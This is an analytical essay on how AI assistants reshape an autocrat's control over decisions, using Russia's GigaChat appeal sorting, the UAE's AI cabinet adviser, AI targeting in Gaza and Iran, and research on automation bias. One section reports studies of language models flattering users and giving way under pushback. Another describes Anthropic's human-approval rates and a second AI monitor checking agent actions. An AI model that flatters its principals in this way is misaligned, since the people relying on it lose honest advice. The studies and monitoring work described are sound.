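When the organisers of Putin's Direct Line broadcast first used GigaChat in 2024, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov promised that the president would have "a complete picture of all the questions received" before it aired, including the problems of particular regions and cities and the ages of the people asking (www1.ru, *Искусственный интеллект впервые поможет обрабатывать вопросы для «Прямой линии» с Путиным*, 2024).

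At a government meeting in November 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told Putin that staff used to get through about half of the appeals to his Direct Line programme before the broadcast, with colossal effort. He said that in 2025 GigaChat read all three million, at an average of three seconds each, and picked out 6,000 that could not wait for the programme (ПРАЙМ, *Греф рассказал, как "Сбер" обрабатывает каждое обращение к прямой линии*, 2026).

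Its job has since grown to include answering calls. According to Kommersant's *Нейросеть выслушает россиян, звонящих на прямую линию* (2026), a GigaChat "operator" has replaced the old answering machine, takes calls at any hour, and can talk for up to 30 minutes. Gref said the machine gave callers one minute to describe their problem, and many got flustered or forgot to leave contact details, so about half of the calls went without a follow-up.

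| Step | Before GigaChat | For the 2026 broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Taking calls | Human operators and a one-minute answering machine | Human operators, with GigaChat taking the calls they can't |
| Writing the appeal | The citizen | The citizen, with GigaChat's help if wanted |
| Reading appeals before the broadcast | Staff, about half of them | GigaChat, all of them |
| Choosing which agency gets the complaint | Staff | GigaChat |
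| Deciding the complaint | The agency | The agency |

Spending three seconds on each of three million appeals would take 2,500 hours, most of the 3,000 hours that the ruler in the earlier examples works in a year. Putin could never have read them himself, so GigaChat saved him no reading. It took over the reading his staff used to do and also covered about a million and a half appeals that nobody had reached in time. By Simon's test, the system relieves the clerks of a great deal of reading, but its effect on Putin's own time depends on how much more they now send him.

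Sberbank's AI expert Alena Kochorova gave a different measure of speed in December 2026, about 100 appeals a minute, according to ПРАЙМ's *"ГигаЧат" обрабатывает в минуту около 100 обращений граждан на прямую линию* (2026). Her figure probably describes how fast people were writing in, and GigaChat may be able to go much faster. The count rose from almost a million on 3 December, according to RIA Novosti's *На прямую линию с Путиным поступило почти миллион обращений* (2026), to almost 1.5 million four days later, or about 87 a minute. If 100 a minute were GigaChat's limit, three million appeals would take almost three weeks, longer than the two weeks or so in which the programme collected them in 2025. These figures don't show how often the sorting was right.

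### What a complete picture adds

Putin could have got much of the national picture without GigaChat. His staff could have read a random sample of 10,000 of the three million appeals. If 5 percent of all appeals were about heating, the sample would almost certainly have put the share between 4.5 and 5.5 percent, which is accurate enough for deciding what a president should talk about. Peskov has also said that the list of questions is roughly the same every year, according to a headline on the state news site that published Vesti's *Не утонем* (2026). Even a good sample would therefore seldom have surprised anyone.

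Reading everything helps far more with rare cases. The same random sample would have contained only about 20 of the 6,000 urgent appeals. The staff would also have learned little from it about any one place. A town of 50,000 people that wrote in at the national rate would account for about 1,000 of the three million appeals, but only three or four in the sample.

Putin's own time still limits both gains when the results have to reach him. Russia has roughly 1,100 towns and cities, and giving each of them two minutes would take him about 37 hours. Spending only five minutes on each of the 6,000 urgent appeals would take him 500 hours, a sixth of his working year, and he would have to finish before the broadcast. The appeals went to officials instead, and according to Gref, work on them began before the programme.

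The system may therefore have helped Putin most by finding people in danger whom his officials could assist without him. A ruler who wants credit for helping them may value this benefit highly. But it does not change his reach, and it raises his coverage only if he would have wanted to decide some of those cases himself and now does.

### One complaint, from the phone call to the repair

A complaint passes through many choices before Putin might act on it. Suppose a pensioner in Kurgan, a city near the southern Urals, rings the programme in early December because her heating has failed. The example is invented, but it follows the steps that Sberbank and the Kremlin have described.

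She decides to complain to Putin rather than to the heating company. Human operators work in shifts, and GigaChat takes the calls they don't have capacity for (Ананьева, *GigaChat-оператор может разговаривать с гражданами для прямой линии до получаса*, 2026). If she gets GigaChat, she may not realise she is talking to a machine, according to Peskov, who also said that it helps people put their thoughts into words (Vesti, *Песков заявил о расширении функционала ИИ при подготовке прямой линии*, 2026).

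She might mention the cold, a neighbour in hospital and three letters that the heating company ignored. The follow-up questions influence which of these ends up in the record, and an official later reads that record. The clerk made the same choice when he cut the widow's four pages to three lines, but the software can also ask for what is missing. Gref said that a GigaChat "helper" asks people who write in for the details they left out, which would let officials settle nine out of ten appeals at the first attempt. If that is true, the helper saves both sides a round of letters.

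She could also have GigaChat write her appeal instead of calling. Vesti's *"Гигачат" помогает подготовить обращение для отправки на прямую линию с Путиным* (2026) describes a tool that turns uploaded documents and old correspondence with agencies into a single text, ready to send. A Sberbank model then reads the appeal as well. Using models from the same company for both steps may make sorting easier, but any detail they tend to overlook could be lost at either step.

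GigaChat then has to classify her case by urgency. Kochorova said that appeals about threats to life or safety, or about acute social injustice, automatically get an additional check and priority, and that people help settle the hardest cases because mistakes there are so serious. A heating failure in a Siberian winter could be classed as a threat to an old woman's life or as a routine utility complaint. If the software classes it as routine, it may never reach the people who check dangerous cases. They review what the model has marked as grave, so its classifications strongly influence what they review.

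The next choice, which a clerk used to make, is where to send the complaint. Peskov says the machine has learned to work out the agency, the sub-agency and the type of question (Life.ru's *Песков рассказал о новых возможностях ИИ на прямой линии Путина* (2026)). This choice may matter more to the pensioner than anything that follows. If her complaint goes to the heating company that ignored her three letters, the company will probably ignore her again. If it goes to a prosecutor, the company may send someone the same day.

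The agency decides whether to restore her heating, as it would have without AI. Several ministries now set up special groups that act on appeals without waiting for the broadcast, a practice the health ministry began in 2025, according to Vesti's *Песков рассказал, как ведомства реагируют на вопросы граждан РФ к прямой линии* (2026).

Putin becomes involved only after that, if at all. Adnkronos' *Kremlin, ‘almost 3 million questions for Putin’* (2025) quotes Peskov as saying that "selected questions" from citizens alternate on air with those from reporters. It is unclear from his phrase who selects them and how much the selectors rely on GigaChat's sorting. Only a few dozen of the three million appeals can get on air, so the selectors decide which Russians Putin hears from there, and their choice shapes what the country sees him care about. They are gatekeepers in Schmitt's sense, even if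 the software has read every appeal.

Putin takes part in the preparation himself. Vzglyad's *Путин провел совещание по подготовке к прямой линии* (2026) reports that he held a Kremlin meeting on 7 December to prepare for the programme. He may well ask for particular topics or cases. The Kremlin has scheduled the 2026 broadcast for 10 December.

The broadcast may affect many more cases than the few Putin takes up. A governor doesn't know which complaint from his region will come up on live television, and he has a strong reason to avoid being the official responsible for it. He might therefore repair the pensioner's heating in the first week of December, just in case. If so, a few dozen answers put pressure on officials over thousands of complaints, somewhat as auditing one firm in a hundred influences the other ninety-nine. GigaChat could strengthen that pressure by making it harder for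 a governor to hope that nobody has read the complaint. But the governor would be afraid of Putin, so the effect would depend on Putin punishing someone now and then.

### What happened to the complaints of 2025

In November 2026 Mikhail Kuznetsov, who heads the People's Front's executive committee, told Putin how officials had handled the previous year's appeals. He said there were more than 3.2 million, which he called a record, although TASS gives 3.25 million for 2015. Agencies had considered 81 percent of them, and half of the complainants confirmed that they were satisfied, 4 percent more than the year before (Псковское агентство информации's *Михаил Кузнецов* (2026)). A third of the appeals they considered ended in the petitioner's favour (Vesti's *Народный фронт* (2026)).

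On these figures, agencies had considered about 2.6 million appeals and granted roughly 860,000. Some 600,000 were still waiting more than ten months after the broadcast, just before the next year's appeals arrived. A larger share of people said they were satisfied (half) than got what they asked for (a third). Some may have been content with a good explanation. The People's Front may also have mostly reached people whose cases had gone well, or people may have been reluctant to complain to Putin's own movement about his officials.

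Software that reads an appeal in three seconds gets the complaint to the right desk sooner, but the complaint then waits there, because the software doesn't supply a heating engineer or money for a road. If Gref is right that the 30-minute calls will bring five times as many detailed appeals, the agencies will have more work for the same engineers. By 7 December, with three days to go, the total was about half of the 2025 figure, so there was no surge yet in the number of appeals. Each appeal could still involve more work, as in the American lawsuits, where filings grew much faster than cases.

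Putin does get a way to compare his officials. Kuznetsov told him that Rostov, Chelyabinsk and three other regions had dealt with nearly all of their appeals, while Kurgan, Dagestan, Ingushetia, Kalmykia and Ivanovo needed to work harder. He also listed agencies that need special attention, including the tax service and the emergencies ministry. Such a list covers three million cases, and Putin can take it in within a minute. It resembles the last step in the dam example, where the assistant checks whether anyone carried out the order. A governor near the bottom can move up either by answering more complaints or by marking more of them as considered.

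Kuznetsov also listed decisions the government made on Putin's instructions in response to the most sensitive appeals. More than 40,000 large families whose income was slightly over the limit received a benefit. Patients can book a doctor online more than 14 days ahead, and glucose monitors for diabetics keep working when the authorities restrict the internet. These decisions are the best evidence in the Russian case for the expansion view. One order on the income limit settled more than 40,000 cases without Putin needing to see any of the families' letters.

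Kuznetsov's list is less impressive on a closer look. It includes a payment to 1.5 million working parents, but Putin signed the law behind it in July 2024, well before anyone sent in a question for the 2025 broadcast. Another example is Viktor Mostakov, a 92-year-old who lived through the siege of Leningrad as a child and was one week short of qualifying for official status as a survivor. He and other veterans appealed to the programme in 2024, and the St Petersburg assembly removed the restriction. A human reader would surely have noticed his letter too, but before GigaChat it would have had only about an even chance of being read before the broadcast.

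For the other decisions, someone had to judge which of three million appeals were the most sensitive. If GigaChat or the People's Front chose them and Putin approved the result, they had much of the control over what he ordered. If he had first asked for a way to help large families just over the limit, and staff then found matching appeals, the decision was his from the start. Kuznetsov's list is consistent with either explanation.

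In the work that Sberbank and the Kremlin describe, GigaChat has mostly taken over choices that clerks used to make. The relocation view predicts that power will go to whatever sorts the papers, and here it has moved from clerks to GigaChat. Putin made a tiny share of the decisions before GigaChat and still did with it. The state's other decisions, from budgets to the war in Ukraine, don't pass through the call-in, and they probably matter to him much more than call-in requests such as heating in Kurgan.

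### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has announced a system closer to the assistant described in the expansion view, one that advises top officials on decisions they are about to make. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the council of ministers that prepares its work, and the boards of all federal bodies and state companies. It would analyse their decisions on the spot and give technical advice.

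If the system had done exactly this, it would have shortened the "options" step of the dam request. It would not have changed which matters reach the cabinet, because the announcement describes advice on decisions and doesn't mention setting the agenda. With a seat on every board, the system would have more information about the state than any minister if it used what it learned on one board to advise another. The boards might then start to agree with one another, like copies of one assistant.

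Plans for the lower levels of government fit the relocation view better. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, announced in January 2025 that it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on digital government by 2027 and automate all of its processes. If it met this target, it could hand much of its routine work to AI agents and would be close to the AI-run administration that view describes. A state that carried out both the cabinet plan and this one would have a better-advised cabinet, but the offices below it would make many more decisions.

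An announcement is evidence of what a government intends, but neither it nor a start date proves that ministers use the system or consider its analysis. Cabinet records could settle much of this if they showed how many items the ministers decided at each meeting before and after January 2026, how often they changed a proposal after the system's analysis, and whether any of those changes went against what the ministry in charge had wanted. If the ministers decided the same number of items and changed nothing, the new member would be ceremonial. A rise in the number of items alone would be harder to interpret, since ministers who approve twice as many proposals in an afternoon may be better informed or may have stopped reading them.

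## How well do people judge what AI puts in front of them?

Ministers who approve twice as many proposals in an afternoon may still be making the decisions themselves, but only if the page the assistant gives them contains the facts that matter and they notice and object when it is wrong. The same is true of a ruler who relies on assistants. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on civil servants, doctors, cadets and programmers.

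### What a summary leaves out

The British government holds around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. A government team called the Incubator for AI built a tool named Consult to analyse the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then labels every response with the themes it finds.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test on 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. For most of them, a single reviewer checked each response's labels from Consult, correcting them if necessary, and changed nothing 73 percent of the time. For another 17,000, two reviewers corrected the same labels separately, and their final labels were identical only 65 percent of the time.

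The evaluation also measures agreement with a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. If a reviewer finds themes A and C in a response and Consult finds only A, Consult has found half of the reviewer's themes and added none, which gives an F1 of two thirds. The average F1 was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers.

The Incubator concludes that Consult does at least as well as people, but the reviewers started from Consult's labels, which weakens that conclusion. If two careless reviewers each changed the labels on a random 27 percent of responses, each would agree with Consult 73 percent of the time but with each other only about 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73), so Consult would seem to do better than either. The real reviewers agreed with each other more often than that, probably because they were correcting some of the same mistakes. But the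 test can't show which labels they would have chosen without seeing Consult's.

In a smaller check, on responses from a campaign website, Consult scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first round, when the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round it scored 0.86. Since the score nearly doubled between rounds, it probably depends a good deal on how much the reviewers chose to change. The Department for Transport tested its own consultation tool blind, against labels that people had produced without it. According to the department's report, as quoted in Highways Magazine, accuracy varied between datasets, partly because the quality of the human labels varied too.

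When reviewers corrected Consult's work, they added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so it had left themes out about three times as often as it had put wrong ones in. The corrections moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, but that check ignored any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses to a question. In 4.5 percent of responses, the reviewers also found a point that wasn't on the list of themes. According to Digital Government Hub, the evaluators of an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation also wanted better detection of missing themes.

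A department that wants to know what most people think can tolerate this, but a ruler often needs the rare letter more. If only 20 of 1,000 letters from the river province mention wet cellars, a summary of the main themes could leave them out, even if they are the only sign that the dam is failing.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) tested how well language models represent minority views when they summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model's summaries represented people who said they held a minority view less well than they represented everyone else. The paper attributes this mainly to models more easily overlooking views that few people express.

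A ruler could ask for the most serious letters instead of the most common themes, or have several assistants read the same letters. *When Models Disagree* (2026) compares the labels that different models give to public comments and examines whether their disagreements can help people interpret the comments. Disagreements are easy to find and would show a ruler which letters to check, but they wouldn't help with a letter that every model overlooks.

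### Facts that never reach the software

Even a perfect summary can't include a note that the software never receives. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. An intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Officers reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its database entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

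The military used AI heavily to choose targets in that campaign, but it is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the school. Officials blamed human error. Some targeting experts think more AI would have helped, because software could compare each target with public maps and flag the odd ones for a person to check.

The fact in Minab went missing by accident, but in an autocracy people also have good reasons to hide facts. *Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), argues that AI can feed autocrats their own errors, because officials massage any figure their careers depend on, and software that learns from such figures learns the massaged version. The article was a reply to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI would turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into a strength.

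The error can then grow. If officials in one province never report unrest because a report would end their careers, the palace's model learns to rate the province as calm. The palace then sends no inspectors, and the lack of bad news becomes further evidence of calm. Democracies get similar errors from their software, but journalists, courts and opposition parties have more chances to point them out.

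Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, concedes that the essay offered plausible claims and little proof. He describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, that comes closer to proof. Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company uses to score posts for political sensitivity, and ran it on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter. Users had learned not to write what they thought, so the data contained little of the language that censors would need to recognise in a crisis. Training the model on more such posts barely improved it, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved it significantly.

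Yang tested censorship software, which is a different kind of system from the assistant a ruler would use today. That assistant would probably run on a language model trained on a great deal of uncensored text, which is roughly the remedy that worked for Yang. This training would help it understand how angry people talk, but it would still depend on the ministries for information about this year's harvest.

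People also find ways around whatever the software looks for. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the November 2022 protests against China's strict Covid rules, when crowds held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. Beijing eased the rules on 7 December. If the protests influenced that decision, the leadership learned of the anger from people protesting in the streets, after local officials had rigidly enforced the rules for nearly three years.

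A commenter on Farrell's post objected that China's rulers have held power since 1949 with informants and local reports, and may not need especially good data. That may be right about staying in power, but deciding what to do about a province takes better information.

### Telling the ruler what he wants to hear

An assistant can also mislead a reader by agreeing with them. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. So an assistant may agree with an autocrat even without the fear that made Stalin's colleagues agree with him.

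*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) measured how sixty language models behave when a user pushes back, and some gave way more often than others. The researchers had to discard a scene about a loan because it ended with the user accusing the model, and any model could deny the accusation while keeping its warning. They replaced it with a scene about a lease, in which the user's last messages ask the model to believe something. If that difference holds more widely, a ruler who shouts at an assistant may get franker advice than one who calmly explains why he is sure.

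Flattery is hard to measure, and the three people who coded a sample of fifty conversations disagreed about where one of the categories began. The scenes also involved everyday matters such as leases, and none of the users could jail the model's developers. An autocrat's engineers might train his assistant to agree even more readily, without being ordered to, if they expect trouble whenever it contradicts him.

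A ruler can check for this quickly. An aide gives two copies of the assistant the same file on a dam, telling one that the ruler wants to repair the dam and the other that he wants to drain the reservoir. If each copy recommends the option the aide said the ruler wanted, he should trust neither. The method fails if the aide is also trying to please him.

### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. People may follow its bad advice, or miss a problem because it raised no alarm. Language models could make this worse because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

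Even experts sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above or below 25 percent to match the AI. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. With a more accurate AI, a larger share of these changes would be right. Under time pressure, the rate of wrong changes stayed at about 7 percent, but the experts' estimates in those cases were further from the truth.

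The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already liked AI. A ruler who can approve an order with one tap but has to dictate a page to change it would probably also let more mistakes through.

People who know their subject and care about the result seem to judge AI output better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The few of the nine that tested experts on the kind of work they really do found much weaker effects, and all four studies that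 found no bias also tested experts this way.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found something similar among future officers. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than 702 members of the public, who had done the same task, to follow wrong advice from the algorithm. But the cadets had volunteered for a survey that took about twelve minutes, so the result doesn't show how they would judge their hundredth target of the day.

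An autocrat has a stake in the outcome. He may also be an expert on security or on his own rivals, but he can't be an expert on dams, taxes and air defence all at once. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI help improves the decisions of a minister or head of government. To test this, a ruler could decide a randomly chosen half of a year's dam requests with an assistant and the other half without, and engineers could compare the dams a few years later.

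Better models are the obvious remedy, but people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Even so, a better assistant can result in fewer bad orders. If an assistant is wrong in ten drafts out of 100 and the ruler catches half, five bad orders go out. If it is wrong in one and the ruler doesn't catch it, one goes out. The better assistant does less harm unless that one order is worse than the other five together.

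Distrust can be just as harmful. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

People also rely less on an AI system when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The same paper notes that explanations can increase reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A ruler could easily adopt the habit of deciding first, but it takes time. If forming his own view adds five minutes to each matter, the five-minute matters in the earlier example take ten, and he can handle 18,000 a year instead of 36,000.

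### The fiftieth request

Few rulers would give up half the gain, so most would probably read faster instead. In Naito's model of overloaded offices, reviewers who run short of time become more lenient. They miss Vp(1 − d) errors, where V is the number of items to review, p is the share of items with an error and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect.

The ruler would have trouble noticing if he began to miss more of the assistant's errors. Suppose he reviews 1,000 drafts, 2 percent of which contain an error, and catches 80 percent of the errors. He catches 16 and misses 4. If the number of drafts increases tenfold and his detection rate falls to a tenth of what it was, he still catches 16 but misses 184, so the assistant seems as reliable to him as before.

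Programmers who use coding agents already have to judge an AI's requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swap one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

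The ruler in the earlier example decides 40 matters a day without an assistant, so he never reaches a fiftieth. With one, he decides 120, and more than half of them come after the fiftieth. He presumably takes more care over his own state than a hired tester does over somebody else's code, but he also works at this pace 300 days a year.

Anthropic responded with a second AI model that checks each action, and it blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had stopped. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, so the testers added less than one percentage point. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the gap is very large.

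A second assistant could protect a ruler in the same way against plainly disastrous orders, such as one to open a dam's gates above a town. It would help less with deciding what a widow can fairly afford, because a checker needs a standard for what counts as wrong. Checkers can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether AI models that search code for security holes rely too much on another program's assurance that the code is safe.

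Another answer is to give people fewer, larger choices. Users approve 97 percent of Claude's individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the users are evidently reading the plans. A ruler could likewise spend an afternoon debating and settling one flood plan for the whole river instead of deciding forty requests for repair money. Others would then decide on the repairs, and might approve some that he would have refused.

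People who tire of requests often stop looking at them. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off all prompts or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

In military targeting, blanket approval can get people killed. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote a book under a pen name that called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and proposed AI as the solution. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system called the Gospel produced 100 a day.

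A related system, Lavender, scored nearly every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. If the 90 percent held for all of them, about 3,700 were not militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that it used AI to incriminate people and said an analyst had to examine every target independently.

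Later reporting was more mixed. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, checking a target took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained units attacked people without any confirmation. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The Post's account only partly supports this, since one of its sources said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

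The Post put the staff of the army's target centre at about 300 soldiers. If each spent eight hours a day on checks, they could get through 37,000 names in less than a day at three minutes per name, but would need 77 days at five hours per name.

Senior commanders' daily reports also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, according to former officials who spoke to the Post. An internal audit had found that some of the systems misunderstood Arabic slang, but commanders who didn't know which findings came from software couldn't treat those findings with more caution.

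The American military has since gone faster, striking more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, about one every four minutes, with the help of an AI targeting system called Maven. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. In an exercise, 20 soldiers with Maven handled a workload that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

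Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate, although supporters of such systems say that they do. He describes a night in Syria in 2019 when Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the commander on the ground called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim.

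An officer who checked the names carefully could reject one, but he had no say in the score that put them on his list. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the score at which a person counted as one. Lavender then marked more people, including police and civil defence workers.

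## Who decides when an assistant filters and drafts?

The officers who lowered Lavender's threshold had more influence over who was on the list than anyone who later approved a name from it. A ruler whose assistant filters and drafts can end up in the same position as those approvers.

### Signing without knowing

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows when someone can have formal authority (the right to decide) without real authority (effective control over the decision). In its model, a principal chooses one of several projects or none, and an agent investigates them and recommends one.

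Suppose the governor with the leaking dam could repair it, lower the water or drain the reservoir. The ruler would prefer to lower the water, which is cheap. The governor wants the repair, because it brings 40 million into his province. Draining the reservoir would leave the town without drinking water, but only someone who has studied the case knows that. If the ruler has studied it, he orders the water lowered, whatever the governor wants. If he hasn't, he does best to approve the repair, because if he chose for himself he might drain the reservoir. Aghion and Tirole's model gives the same result for an uninformed principal, and they call it rubber-stamping.

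So a ruler with too many matters to study loses control of most of them without giving up his right to decide any. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions the executive makes. Before counting the cost of his own time, the ruler's average gain from a matter is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B.

B is what the best option is worth to the ruler, and E is the chance that he knows the case well enough to pick it. The chance that the agent knows the case is e. The last term, c, is the share of B that the ruler gets, on average, from the option the agent likes best, so it measures how far their wishes agree.

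### Better informed and less in control

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 orders a year go out in the ruler's name. He has time to study 2,000 and gets to know half of those well, so he really decides 1,000, or 10 percent. The best order in each matter is worth 100 to him. The ministries always have a proposal ready (e = 1), worth 60 to him on average. The average order is then worth 64 (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60).

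An AI assistant now explains cases so well that he gets to know 90 percent of those he studies.

| Situation | Orders | Studied | Known well | Share really decided by the ruler | Average value of an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 64 |
| Assistant explains cases better | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18% | 67 |
| The same, with five times the orders | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% | 61 |
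| The same, and he studies three times as many | 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 10.8% | 64 |
| Five times the orders, 2,000 studied, proposals worth 90 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% | 90 |

As in the earlier examples, when orders grow fivefold, the ruler decides more cases but a smaller share of the total. Studying three times as many cases barely restores his share.

In the last row he decides only 3.6 percent of the orders himself, yet he gets almost everything he wants, because the proposals are close to what he would have chosen. An autocrat may therefore gain more from proposals that match his wishes than from extra hours of study. But someone or something else still makes those decisions, and he has to trust that their choices match his wishes.

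The theory also assumes that the ruler can tell when he is well informed. If a fluent summary has misled him, he may overrule a governor who was right.

### What the ruler can fix himself

The ruler decides the cases he knows well and can set general rules for the rest. He also has some control over cases he hasn't studied. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the worst option. For example, a ruler who doesn't understand dams can still demand an engineer's proof that the town will keep its drinking water. This works only if he, or someone he trusts, can verify the proof.

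The autocrat may also know that a proposal isn't what he would have chosen but let it stand because the matter is small. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since he could have overruled the agent and chose not to. A superior known for stepping in only on important matters gives subordinates a reason to keep working on minor ones.

Since a signature doesn't show which of these happened, Aghion and Tirole suggest asking the people involved, checking who benefits from the decisions, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, or seeing whom people court. The ambassadors who spent hours in İzzet Pasha's little room evidently thought he had real authority in the Ottoman palace.

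Counting the drafts he changes is the easiest way for a ruler to measure his control over an assistant, but it can mislead. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect their superior to reject. An assistant that has learned the ruler's taste will do something similar, so if he changes no drafts in a year, he could have complete control or none.

A better test would be to swap in wrong drafts, as Anthropic swapped in dangerous commands. An aide could replace the real drafts on fifty randomly chosen matters and hold back any orders the ruler signs until he has reviewed them again. If he signs nearly all fifty wrong drafts, whoever writes the drafts is deciding those matters.

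### The people who write the instructions

Someone has to tell the assistant what counts as important, and that person gains some of the power clerks used to have. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed a similar change in two Dutch agencies.

Officials at the Dutch education ministry once had wide discretion over which students got a grant and how much they received. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that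 staff only had to type in the students' forms. The computer then decided and printed the letter, and a person looked at the case only if the student formally objected.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Under the system introduced that year, cameras record the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. Under the new law, prosecutors can no longer reduce the fine when a driver proves that a traffic sign was missing.

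Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion passed from the officials who met the public to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the law into software. These people choose the definitions and decide what vague terms mean. For example, a court rejected the way the designers of the student-grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in this as well as losses. An official's dislike of an applicant can no longer affect the grant, and they cite research in similar agencies that found a strong improvement in the legal quality of decisions. They limit their claim to offices that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. A rule such as "if the income is below this figure, pay that amount" is much easier to turn into software than a list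 of interests to weigh. Language models weaken that limit because they can attempt to apply an instruction like "a fair share". Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later apply their argument to agencies that use data science to plan their interventions.

The staff who instruct a ruler's assistant are in the same position as the Dutch designers. Suppose they tell it to forward only spending requests above 5 million to the ruler. The governor can split his 40 million into nine requests of about 4.4 million each, and the ruler will never hear of the dam. Nobody has disobeyed the ruler, and the staff may have chosen 5 million simply because it is a round number.

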